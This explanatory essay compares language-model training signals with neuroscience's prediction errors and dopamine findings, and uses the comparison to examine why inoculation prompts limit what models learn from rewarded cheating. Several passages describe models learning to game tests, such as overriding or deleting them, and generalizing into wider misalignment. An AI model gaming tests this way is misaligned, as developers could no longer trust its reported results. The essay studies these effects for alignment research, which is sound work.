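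A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the prompt affects the log-odds of a cheat through two connections in a row, with strengths u and v, so it contributes u × v. A gradient step changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, which raises the contribution in proportion to u² + v². Suppose the same step also raises the general tendency to cheat by 1 unit. If the prompt already favors the cheat, with u = v = 2, its contribution rises by 8 units, and about 89 percent of the total change disappears when the prompt is removed. If the connections are weak, with u = v = 0.5, the contribution rises by only half a unit, and two thirds of the total change remains without the prompt.

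A gradient depends on the answer and the prompt present during the update, so whether that prompt produced the answer does not itself affect the update. This is a difficulty for the argument, but the original prompt can still matter because different prompts lead to different cheats. A model told to override the tests will tend to do that, while one told to behave may find a subtler shortcut, and an instruction to override the tests does not make that shortcut more likely.

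This matters for recontextualization, a related method in which the model answers under a prompt that discourages cheating and is then trained on the same answers under a prompt that permits it. The method avoids encouraging cheats during sampling, but the cheats that do occur may have little connection to the permissive prompt. One remedy would be to train only on answers that are also likely under that prompt. Likelihood would then be used to test whether the prompt accounts for the behavior, rather than to measure the size of the update.

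Dubiński and colleagues' trivia experiment offers some indirect support, although it involved no reward. After training on its own wrong answers, GPT-4.1 misbehaved under the exact inoculation prompt but not under a similar harmless prompt or one with the opposite meaning. Training on its own answers apparently tied the behavior more closely to the prompt that produced it. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited substantially from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

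In the calculation, the size of the advantage affects how fast both routes grow, but not each route's share of the change. A rewarded cheat could therefore produce a large positive reward prediction error and a large update, and most of what the model learned could still disappear when the prompt is removed.

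## Brain signals for surprise that is not about reward

Likelihood surprise may have a counterpart in the brain even if that counterpart is not reward prediction error. Neuroscientists measure surprise in many ways, and most of their measures leave reward out. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions and shows how they are related.

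The paper sorts definitions of surprise into four groups. In its example, someone expects a sunny morning but opens the curtains and finds the street covered in snow. Prediction surprise measures how far the snow departs from what the person expected. Change-point surprise measures how strongly the snow suggests that the weather pattern has shifted. Confidence-corrected surprise also takes into account how sure the person was. Information gain measures how much the snow changes the person's beliefs, such as whether to trust the forecast next time.

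These quantities can differ greatly. If someone has tossed a coin thousands of times and knows it is fair, each new toss has a surprisal of 0.69 nats but hardly changes their beliefs about the coin. Change-point surprise can also set how fast a learner should revise its beliefs. Suppose the world changes abruptly on one day in ten, and today's event is ten times as probable after a change as it is under the learner's current beliefs. The learner should then give about 53 percent of the weight to starting afresh and the rest to its old beliefs.

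Surprisal belongs to the first group, and so does

state prediction error = 1 − probability the learner gave to what happened next

This has the same form as 1 − π. It also equals 1 − exp(−surprisal), so it always rises and falls with surprisal. A brain signal that rises with one also rises with the other, and an experiment can distinguish them only by the exact shape of the signal's relation to each.

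Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that if a one-hot vector represents the event, the absolute differences between that vector and the predicted probabilities add up to twice the state prediction error. The same differences make up the logit gradient. In the farmer example, the gradient entries for "chicken" have sizes of 0.21, 0.31 and 0.10, which add up to 0.62, twice the state prediction error of 0.31.

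Reward appears in the taxonomy as the unsigned reward prediction error, the size of the error without its sign. This also counts as prediction surprise, but the prediction is about reward rather than the next state. Suppose a person will enter one of two rooms, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and both rooms pay 10 cents. Entering the less likely room gives a state prediction error of 0.7 and no reward prediction error. If the person instead knows which room comes next, but it pays either 0 or 20 cents with equal probability, the state prediction error is zero and the reward prediction error is plus or minus 10 cents.

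The framework treats a learner's own action as a cue that helps to predict the next observation. The probability of the action itself does not count toward the surprise. The match with 1 − π is therefore closest when a language model trains on fixed text, because the next token is then an observation. A token the model samples is an action, so it needs a different comparison.

### Learning a map without rewards

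Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for the state prediction error in the brains of 18 people. Each trial began with the same abstract picture. The participant pressed a left or right button and reached one of two other pictures, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A second press led to one of three final pictures, again partly by chance.

For the first 80 trials, the researchers told the participants which buttons to press, and no picture paid anything. They then explained that the final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and let the participants choose freely for another 80 trials. Thirteen of the 18 made the better choice on their first free trial (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). A learner that tracked only rewards could not have done this, because the first 80 trials had no rewards. The participants seem to have learned which pictures followed which,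 and then combined that knowledge with the new information about payoffs.

The researchers modeled the map as a set of probabilities, one for each picture that could follow a given picture and button press. After each transition,

- the probability of the picture that appeared rises by η × (1 − its probability)
- the probability of every other picture falls by η × its probability

Here η is the learning rate, and a value of about 0.2 fitted the participants' choices best. If two pictures each start with a probability of 0.5, the first one to appear produces an error of 0.5 and its probability rises to 0.6. If it appears again, the error is 0.4 and its probability rises to 0.68. If the other picture comes next, the error is 0.68.

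These changes are η times the vector obtained by subtracting the probabilities from the one-hot vector, which is also the logit gradient. But this learner adds the changes to the probabilities, whereas a language model changes its logits by adjusting parameters, so equal errors can lead to very different amounts of learning. With a learning rate of 0.2, the model of Gläscher and colleagues raises the probability of an event from 0.01 to 0.208. Adding the same changes to the logits of a softmax with two options would raise it only to about 0.015.

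A mixture of two learners fitted the participants' later choices better than either learner alone. One learner planned with the map, and the other learned the value of each choice from reward. The weight on the map-based learner started at 63 percent and fell to about 26 percent within ten free trials.

Brain scans, which measured blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, also separated the two kinds of learning. Activity rose with the state prediction error in the lateral prefrontal cortex, toward the front of the brain, and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove nearer the back. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, instead tracked the reward prediction error. Gläscher and colleagues found no effect of the state prediction error there, even with a lenient statistical threshold. Both cortical areas also responded to the state prediction error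 in the first session, when the reward prediction error was zero throughout.

The signal around the right intraparietal sulcus may have helped people learn the map. Participants with a stronger signal there during the first session made more correct choices early in the second (a correlation of 0.57). The correlations in the prefrontal cortex were weaker and not significant, but 18 people are too few to establish that the two areas differ.

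The brain activity might reflect attention to an unexpected picture rather than a prediction error. To test this, the researchers compared the state prediction error with the unsigned reward prediction error, since an unexpected payment should attract at least as much attention as an unexpected picture. The state prediction error explained activity near the intraparietal sulcus significantly better, but in the prefrontal cortex the difference passed only a lenient statistical threshold. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot completely rule out attention.

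*Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021) found a similar division in 28 people. Reward prediction error again appeared in the ventral striatum, while state prediction error appeared in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, a region hidden in a fold on the side of the brain.

Map learning and reward learning are less clearly separated inside the striatum. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected predictions from a map as well as predictions learned directly from reward. This activity could still be a reward prediction error rather than a state prediction error, because a person can use a map to work out how much reward to expect.

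### Unexpected words

Reading allows a more direct comparison with language models, because people and models can process the same text. The N400 is a negative swing in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is larger for unexpected words. After "She stirred her coffee with a", "trumpet" produces a larger N400 than "spoon", although neither word brings the reader a reward. People also tend to spend longer reading unexpected words. Surprisal from a language model helps predict both the size of the N400 and reading time.

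Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones but have often predicted reading times less well, apparently because they have learned to expect rare names and technical terms that still slow people down. The N400 also depends on meaning. "Fork" would be an odd ending to the sentence about coffee, but it produces a smaller response than "trumpet" because it is closely related to "spoon". Token probability is therefore a useful estimate of a reader's surprise, with errors that depend on the model and the word.

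### An error about the animal's own actions

A reader's surprise is a response to words that someone else chose. When a language model samples a token itself, the token's surprise is more like an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the animal expected to take it.

In *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, Bogacz (2020) proposed that some dopamine neurons represent the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one. The proposal builds on a theory of habit by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in which habits and goal-directed choices are learned from different errors. The goal-directed system learns how much reward each action brings, while the habit system learns which action usually follows in a given situation, regardless of the reward currently available.

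In a simple rule of this kind, every action has a habit strength between 0 and 1. After each choice,

change in habit strength = learning rate × (taken − habit strength)

where "taken" is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for all others. Suppose a mouse turns left each time it hears a low tone, and the learning rate is 0.2. The strength of turning left rises from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.36, and it would rise just as much if the turns earned nothing.

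*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for such a signal in mice. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, where it heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones. The tones indicated whether to go to the left or right port for water. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the ventral striatum and the tail (rear end) of the striatum.

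In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It barely responded to the water and did not respond significantly to the sounds when the researchers played them at other times. The movement response also depended on how predictable the movement was, as this comparison with the ventral striatum shows.

| Change in the task | Tail of the striatum, during the movement | Ventral striatum |
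|---|---|---|
| More training | Smaller response | Larger response to the sound, after an initial fall |
| Same correct choice after the same sound last time | Smaller response | Larger response to the sound |
| White noise in place of the familiar sound | Larger response | Smaller response to the sound |
| More or less water than expected | No significant change | Change in line with reward prediction error |

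The decline during training remained after Greenstreet and colleagues accounted for the mice's speed and turning angle. Accounting for these matters because a response to movement alone could also shrink if the mice came to move differently.

The evidence that the signal does not respond to reward is weaker because the researchers excluded eight mice for showing reward responses in recordings aimed at the tail. Earlier studies had not seen such responses there, and the researchers used imaging in six of these mice to check whether the fibers had missed the tail. The precaution was reasonable, but the exclusions make the absence of reward responses in the remaining mice less informative.

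To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain for 0.15 seconds while the mouse was at the central port. They did this when the sound called for a movement toward the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose that side. The stimulation did not make them more likely to choose it on the same trial, which suggests that it changed what they learned. Stimulating the tail when the mouse reached a side port had no significant effect, and neither did stimulating the ventral striatum at the moment of choice.

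The mice did not seem to find stimulation of the tail of the striatum pleasant or unpleasant, since they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. When they could freely choose ports in a separate test, they came to favor a port paired with stimulation of the ventral striatum, but not one paired with stimulation of the tail.

Natural dopamine signals had similar effects. After a large dopamine response in the tail of the striatum, mice were more likely to repeat their choice and followed a more similar path on the next trial. The first analysis included only four mice, and the second only six.

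### How close this comes to a log-probability gradient

The action prediction error is the closest known biological counterpart to the log-probability gradient. Both compare what the learner did with how strongly that action was expected, and neither includes reward. In the simple habit rule, the error is 1 minus the action's strength for the action taken, and the negative of the action's strength for every other action. If the strengths are probabilities, these errors equal the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the logits.

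The similarity also explains why this kind of learning is not enough by itself. If a mouse's habit system already predicts exactly how often the mouse turns left and right, the system's errors average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the average policy gradient.

Greenstreet and colleagues saw the same limitation in a computer model. The simulated mouse kept choosing left and right about equally when it had only the value-free system. It learned the task when it had only a reward-based system, and learned faster when it had both. Reward drove nearly all of the early learning, and once the choices became consistent, the value-free system learned the pattern and strengthened it.

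In effect, the reward-based system supplies examples and the value-free system copies them, much as a language model learns to copy fixed responses in supervised fine-tuning. The examples can reflect what earned reward, even though the copying rule does not use reward. This arrangement also fits the effects of damaging or silencing the tail. Mice with damage to the tail learned more slowly and reached lower peak performance. In other mice, temporarily silencing output neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, and had consistent effects only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

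Habit theories differ on what the habit system copies from the reward-based system. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) contrasts learning from individual actions with learning from the full set of probabilities behind them. If the reward-based system chooses left 80 percent of the time and the habit system predicts left 50 percent of the time, learning from actions gives an error of 0.5 after a left turn and −0.5 after a right turn. These errors average 0.3, which is the error that learning from the probabilities would give every time. Supervised fine-tuning on one sampled answer resembles learning from actions, while training one language model to match all of another's token probabilities resembles learning from the probabilities.

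The recorded dopamine signal shrinks as an action becomes more predictable, but it could follow surprisal or another decreasing function of probability rather than exactly 1 − π. Dopamine also reaches many connections at once, whereas a log-probability gradient specifies a separate change for each parameter.

A more important difference for the comparison with inoculation prompts is that a language model uses the same probabilities to sample a token and to determine how surprising it is, whereas in the theories of habit, one system can choose an action while another predicts it. Suppose a trainee who has never taken a shortcut takes one because a supervisor asks for it. The instruction makes the shortcut likely, but the trainee's habit system may not yet expect it, so the action prediction error could be as large as it would be without permission. Similarly, mice showed a larger response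 to a familiar movement when it followed the unfamiliar white noise. A prompt that reduces likelihood surprise therefore need not reduce even the action prediction error.

### Dopamine and events of equal value

Some dopamine signals also respond to what a reward is, independently of its value. Suppose a rat likes chocolate and banana milk equally and expects chocolate. If it gets banana, the reward prediction error about total value is zero, even though the rat did not expect banana.

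The blocking experiments with altered rewards showed that animals can learn from such a change. *Ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex are both required* argues that this learning requires an internal model that includes the identity of the expected reward, which a simple temporal-difference learner lacks. Studies in rats and humans suggest that dopamine is involved. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, conclude from these studies that brief dopamine signals contain much richer information than total value.

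Some of this information concerns events with no reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of dopamine release in rats during sensory preconditioning. In this task, an animal first experiences two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone and then a light. Later, the light is paired with food, and a final test shows whether the animal now also reacts to the tone. Nothing has value in the first stage, so a standard temporal-difference error would be zero at every step.

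Dopamine release still correlated with errors in predicting the neutral cues, in both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, a region above it. During the later stage, dopamine release correlated with errors in predicting reward. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected a value that the rats had to infer, because they had never received food after the first cue. Costa and colleagues found that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex supported this inference.

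These results fit the earlier finding by Sharpe and colleagues that stimulating dopamine neurons can teach rats what follows a cue without giving the cue value. They also suggest that the anatomical division by Gläscher and colleagues is too simple, because an error about neutral events can appear in a region known for reward prediction error. The results from the two methods could still be compatible, because a scanner measures blood oxygen across many kinds of cells and may miss a signal specific to dopamine.

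### Replies that keep value in the error

A value-based account can explain some of these findings if it allows more than one prediction of reward. Suppose some neurons predict chocolate milk and others predict banana milk. When banana replaces chocolate, the error for banana is +1 and the error for chocolate is −1. The total is zero, but a dopamine neuron's firing rate can rise further than it can fall, so the average response across both groups could still increase. The response would then be sensitive to the reward's identity, even though each error still measured an amount of reward.

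The neutral cues in the experiment by Costa and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because no reward was involved. New events might be slightly rewarding in themselves, and some dopamine neurons respond to novelty, but a reward for novelty would not by itself explain a response to a familiar cue in an unexpected place in a sequence. The account would need a further assumption, for example that animals also value information about which events follow which.

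Value-based errors may also explain much of the dopamine activity related to actions. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum could represent action prediction errors. But the 2024 study *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region long associated with habits, responded mainly to outcomes and most closely resembled errors in the predicted value of actions. The case for a value-free signal is therefore stronger in the tail of the striatum than elsewhere in it.

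Other researchers have proposed that dopamine in the tail of the striatum represents errors in predicting threats. Dopamine there responds to air puffs and loud sounds, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to a threatening visual stimulus in the same mice that showed action prediction errors. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. The threat account does not easily explain why stimulating the tail strengthened choices without making the mice avoid anything.

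Recent work also continues to support the original theory. In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) describe a new experiment as confirming that dopamine drives learning by producing a reward prediction error, not simply by making the reward seem more valuable. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original theory "probably too simple" and try to reconcile it with findings that it does not explain. Reward prediction error can therefore remain a good account of many dopamine neurons even if others respond to unexpected actions, threats or neutral events.

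## Which comparisons between language models and brains hold

Someone who wants to apply the inoculation results to people, on the grounds that permission shrinks the dopamine response to a reward, needs four claims:

1. Permission makes a behavior more likely.
2. Training on a more likely behavior produces a smaller gradient.
3. A smaller gradient is a smaller reward prediction error.
4. Permission should therefore limit what people, and AI systems that learn as brains do, learn from rewarded misbehavior.

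Permission usually makes a behavior more likely, and a more likely behavior usually produces a smaller gradient. The argument fails because that gradient is not a reward prediction error.

### Where the argument fails

A prompt makes a behavior more likely only if the model understands the prompt and the prompt describes the behavior closely enough. The description may have to be very close. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports one attempt to prevent misaligned behavior in which the only prompt that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt that had generated the training data. This is consistent with the explanation from surprise, since vague prompts may fail because they don't make the specific answers in the data likely. But "permission" is then a poor word for what the prompt provides, because a supervisor who tells a trainee to cut corners if necessary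 gives permission without making any particular shortcut much more likely.

The claim about gradients also has exceptions. A very unlikely token can become a hundred times more likely with almost no change in its logit gradient. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a permissive prompt can make the average update larger because the model cheats more often. This second exception matters less, because a burst of dopamine follows a single act an animal has already performed. The fair comparison is with the update from a single sampled cheat, which usually shrinks as cheating becomes more likely.

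But small updates can't be the whole explanation if the model learns to cheat anyway. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses an Anthropic study in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but no longer learned to misbehave in other ways.

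*Anatomy of Post-Training* gives the strongest defense of the third claim. Like the log-ratio identity, it starts from the optimal policy under a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. It then treats the reward as a sum of terms for separate concepts, such as helpfulness or flattery, which it assumes are statistically independent. Suppose a prompt raises the log-probability of flattering responses by about as much as training on the flattery term would have. Training under that prompt then teaches the model only what the other terms reward, so in this sense the prompt subtracts the flattery term from the reward.

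The paper's experiments fit this account. The researchers altered 5 percent of the training data so that Llama-3.1-8B picked up traits such as overconfidence. An inoculation prompt substantially reduced these traits, as did subtracting a score for the trait directly from the reward.

However, the subtraction assumes that the data determine where training should end up. Tan and colleagues' explanation, in which the prompt narrows a gap, makes a similar assumption. If the reward is fixed instead, the target depends on the starting point. The table compares the two cases. For supervised fine-tuning, 90 percent of the examples show cheating. For reinforcement learning, cheating earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0, and β is 0.5.

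| Training | Cheating before training | Cheating at the optimum | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary prompt | 1% | 90% | 6.8 |
| Supervised, permissive prompt | 50% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Fixed reward, ordinary prompt | 1% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Fixed reward, permissive prompt | 50% | 88% | 2.0 |

With a fixed reward, the change in log-odds is the difference in reward divided by β, whatever the starting probability. The permissive prompt reduces what the model has to learn from supervised fine-tuning by about two thirds, but doesn't change what it has to learn from the reward. A monkey's juice is a fixed reward in this sense because the monkey gets the same amount even when it was almost certain to reach for the lever.

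### Four comparisons that hold

Several other comparisons between language models and brains hold, but in different respects. Two quantities match in formula if the same calculation gives both, in function if they do the same job in learning, and in mechanism if the parts that produce and use them work in the same way. A match in formula helps predict when a signal will be large. Predicting what a learner will learn from the signal also requires a match in function, and predicting the effect of a drug or an injury requires a match in mechanism.

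In this table, pretraining means a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

| In a language model | In a brain | Formula | Function | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient in pretraining | State prediction error | Yes | Partly | No known match |
| Surprisal of a word | N400 and reading time | Partly | Partly | No known match |
| 1 − π for a sampled token | Action prediction error | Yes, in the simplest habit rule | Partly | No known match |
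| Advantage, or a critic's temporal-difference error | Reward prediction error | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The argument about permission takes 1 − π from one row and reward prediction error from another.

Pretraining and state prediction error serve only partly the same function, because a language model's predictions are also its behavior. A person who learns to predict a colleague's jokes does not automatically start telling them. Steven Byrnes calls what language models do "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, and considers it profoundly different from anything in biology, including human imitation.

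A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times, according to Asterisk. Dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the remembered song or further from it, so the bird learns to imitate by trial and error, using a reward it generates internally. A language model trained on a written version of the song would make each note more probable without first having to produce a wrong one. Learning from action prediction errors may be the nearest biological equivalent to this training, since it makes actions habitual without reward, but the animal has to perform the actions itself.

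Surprisal predicts readers' responses, though imperfectly, and would do so even if readers learned nothing from the text. In a language model, by contrast, surprisal is the quantity that training reduces.

1 − π resembles action prediction error more closely in formula than in function. In the mouse experiments, the dopamine signal strengthened an action whether or not the mouse was rewarded for it, whereas a policy gradient update with a negative advantage makes the action less likely.

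Advantage and reward prediction error both measure, in units of reward, how far an outcome differed from expectation, and both can strengthen or weaken the preceding behavior. Their mechanisms are a little alike, because in each case one number can scale changes at many connections, but they otherwise differ. A mouse's brain seems to subtract recent value from current value in its own circuits, while a program outside the language model calculates the advantage. GRPO also compares several answers to the same prompt, which an animal can't do because it lives through each moment only once.

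### Inoculation and blocking

Inoculation resembles blocking more than it resembles a small response to juice. The prompt corresponds to the light that already predicts food, the ordinary request corresponds to the added sound, and the cheating answer corresponds to the food. The "You are Bob" experiment also had much the same stages as Kamin's, because the model learned to answer in Spanish under that prompt before the inoculation training began.

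Suppose the log-odds of cheating are b + c, where b is a general tendency and c is the prompt's contribution. After training on one cheat,

change in b = learning rate × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of cheating with the prompt present. If b is −4.6 and the prompt contributes nothing, p is 0.01 and b rises by 0.99 times the learning rate. If the prompt contributes 9.2, p is 0.99 and b rises by only 0.01 times the learning rate. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same structure, with reward minus total prediction in place of 1 − p.

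Any learning rule will produce blocking if several cues contribute to one prediction and the error in that prediction drives learning. Finding blocking in a language model, which predicts the next token, is therefore not evidence that the model learns from reward as an animal does.

The difference shows when an experimenter tries to undo the blocking. Giving a rat twice as much food restores learning about the sound. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to double, so the experimenter would have to change the training answer. If a prompt leads the model to expect hard-coded outputs, an answer that cheats by deleting the test would still produce a large error. This could be why an inoculation prompt sometimes has to describe the training data in such detail. Rats can also learn from a change in the type of food, even when its value stays the same, which is a closer parallel to fine-tuning than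 ordinary blocking is.

Blocking does not account for everything an inoculated model learns. Models have picked up a whole persona under a prompt that only told them to adopt an unexpected character. They should have learned little if that prompt had already predicted the training answers almost perfectly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, cues about a sandbox or a simulation, and often plain English synonyms for the invented token, also brought out misbehavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* also suggests that inoculated behavior stays accessible, though its evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

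Context-dependent learning is a better parallel for this part of inoculation. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes gives the example of an animal that learns to fear lions and later learns that caged lions are harmless. The animal is better off keeping both lessons than unlearning the fear, because it should still fear lions in unfamiliar places.

### "Dopamine neurons" in a language model

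*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* reports something closer to a reward prediction error inside language models. Its "neurons" are individual numbers in the list of activations that one layer passes to the next. The researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether a model would answer a problem correctly. The probe predicted about as well after they removed its least important inputs, leaving fewer than 1 percent of the activations. They called the remaining activations value neurons.

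The probe's predictions are only moderately good. Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it will not, the probe gave the higher score to the one the model will solve about 67 percent of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time, and predicting from question length alone was right 62 percent of the time. The probe did considerably better when applied to the activations at the end of an answer, usually exceeding 80 percent.

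To find "dopamine neurons", the researchers divided answers into paragraphs and generated several continuations from the end of each one. They used the continuations to estimate each paragraph's temporal-difference error, which is how much it had changed the chance of success. A second probe learned to predict these changes from the model's activations. In the paper's examples, one activation in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a logical error.

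The overall relation was weaker than the examples suggest. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the predicted and estimated changes averaged 0.28 across layers for changes larger than 0.3, and 0.15 for all changes larger than 0.1. Using the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step still raised average accuracy on a mathematics benchmark to 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random.

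The researchers also tested whether the model needs its value neurons. In one model, setting the top 1 percent of them to zero in a single layer reduced mathematics accuracy from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across four layers. Doing the same to random activations left accuracy at 74.6 percent. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where they tested it. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, partly because the chosen activations may overlap with unusually large ones. The drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that the chosen activations represented value, since a model can lose mathematical ability in many ways.

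Even if these activations accurately represent errors in expected success, they are not the signal that trains the model. They occur while the model generates text, when its parameters are fixed. During reinforcement learning, a separate program scores the finished answer, subtracts a baseline and multiplies the log-probability gradient by the result. This calculation does not use the "dopamine neurons" to set how strongly the answer is reinforced.

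Forcing a model's "dopamine neurons" to a high value would differ from stimulating a rat's dopamine neurons. If the model's answers and their scores stayed the same, GRPO would calculate the same advantages. The gradient might change somewhat, because it depends on the activations, but training would not treat any answer as better than expected.

Value neurons also seem to exist before any training on reward. The researchers compared the top 1 percent of neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B with those in two versions later trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, the overlaps were 0.28 and 0.29, compared with about 0.005 by chance. Pretraining may produce them because a solution that has gone wrong tends to continue differently from one that is going well, so tracking success helps to predict the text.

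Developers could connect the two signals by using a probe's output as a reward or a baseline, and the paper suggests that probes might guide training. It also says that its terms draw an analogy between computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence.

### What permission changes for a person

When the supervisor in the earlier example asks the trainee to take a shortcut, that permission can make the shortcut more likely, raise the approval the trainee expects, change how rewarding the result feels, and change what the act suggests about the trainee's character. Only the expected approval and the felt reward appear directly in the reward prediction error.

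Suppose the trainee finishes early and receives praise worth 1. In every row of this table, the trainee is 95 percent likely to take the shortcut. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Reward obtained | Reward expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee expects little approval | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Permission raises the expected approval | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trainee feels guilt worth 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
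| Permission removes the guilt, expectation unchanged | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Permission removes the guilt, and the trainee expects this | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If permission mainly makes praise more predictable, the reward prediction error shrinks, as hoped in the original argument. But it shrinks because the trainee expects more approval, since the likelihood of the act is the same throughout. If permission mainly relieves guilt, the error can grow from 0.3 to 0.8, and the trainee may form a stronger habit than without permission. If the trainee also expects the full relief, the error stays at 0.3.

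Treating guilt as a reduction in reward fits Byrnes's theory of the brain. An article in Asterisk illustrates the theory with a related feeling, the shame a scientist feels after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. According to the theory, the shame comes largely from innate circuits that generate a negative reward. These circuits have no concept of a scientist or of status, so learned predictors must connect such concepts to the innate signals. According to the article, the theory's details are far from validated.

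The timing of the error also matters. Suppose the trainee expects a reward of 0.2 before asking, and the supervisor's permission raises this to 0.9. In temporal-difference learning without discounting, the permission produces an error of 0.7, and the later praise produces another 0.1. The errors still total 0.8, but most of that now comes before the shortcut, so it should mainly strengthen whatever led to the permission, such as asking for it.

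Taking the shortcut can change the trainee's view of their own character even without a reward. Suppose the trainee thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are dishonest. If dishonest people would take the shortcut unasked half the time and honest people 5 percent of the time, taking it unasked should raise that estimate to about 53 percent. If a supervisor asks for the shortcut, dishonest people might take it 95 percent of the time and honest people 90 percent, so taking it would leave the estimate at about 10 percent.

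This inference depends on how much more likely the act is for one kind of person than for the other. An act that each kind would perform only 2 percent of the time is very surprising but would leave the estimate at 10 percent. The calculation is close to the explanation Betley and colleagues give for their models.

*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* applies similar reasoning to language models. On this account, a model's pretraining text gives it a range of possible characters, including a good AI and an evil one, and rewarding it for cheating can shift it toward the evil one. The post proposes adding text about an AI that cheats on tests but is otherwise good, so that a model could learn to cheat without becoming evil. If people generalize from their own actions in a similar way, permitting misbehavior could limit its wider effects without weakening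 the specific habit.

### What permission would do to a brain-like AI

Byrnes's theory separates learning about the world from learning about reward. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds a model of the world, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies mostly innate rewards. The world-model improves by predicting sensory input, and *Big picture of phasic dopamine* treats that kind of learning as unrelated to dopamine. Another part of the learning subsystem predicts how rewarding a thought or plan will be.

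Suppose engineers build an AI with this design and give it a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests. If a user permits it to cheat, its world-model may predict that it will cheat, so the cheating causes little state prediction error. But passing the tests still earns 1, so if the AI expected 0.2, the reward prediction error is 0.8 with or without permission. Permission would shrink this error only if it also made the AI more confident of passing, for example by alerting it to a loophole. If the engineers had included a penalty for disapproval, permission might remove the penalty and make the error larger.

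Parts of the theory have changed since Byrnes published it. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* has carried a warning about important errors since January 2023. Byrnes has since called practically all of its neuroanatomy at least partly wrong, and its proposal for how the brain calculates reward prediction errors very strange. That proposal implied that no part of the brain uses temporal-difference learning, but the later version of the theory includes a predictor closely related to that method. The example of the AI and its tests does not depend on the withdrawn parts, because it needs only a reward, an expectation and a separate world-model.

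Byrnes still mostly stands by the post's reasons why a brain might use several kinds of training signal. One of these signals would partly support the original comparison. If something hits an animal on the head, its brainstem can determine that the animal should have flinched a moment earlier, and a dopamine signal could train it to flinch next time. This error would not measure reward, and it would shrink as the flinch became more reliable, much as 1 − π shrinks in supervised fine-tuning. But the proposal covers involuntary reactions, for which the brainstem can identify the right response afterward. It can't do this for a decision like whether to take a shortcut at work, so that decision has to depend on reward.

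In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that language models and reinforcement-learning agents are such different kinds of algorithm that results for one do not carry over to the other. For example, he says that the game-playing system MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. A language model in supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, learns without any reward. Byrnes's warning is too broad if it covers every quantity, since advantages and temporal-difference errors have the same formulas in both kinds of algorithm, but it does apply to the inoculation experiments that used only supervised fine-tuning.

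A brain-like AI would also keep learning after its developers released it, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Byrnes expects such an AI to settle into whatever behavior suits its reward function and the real world, and he expects its early training to have little lasting influence. If cheating still brought reward after release, the AI could learn to cheat then without anyone's permission, even if it had learned little from cheating before.
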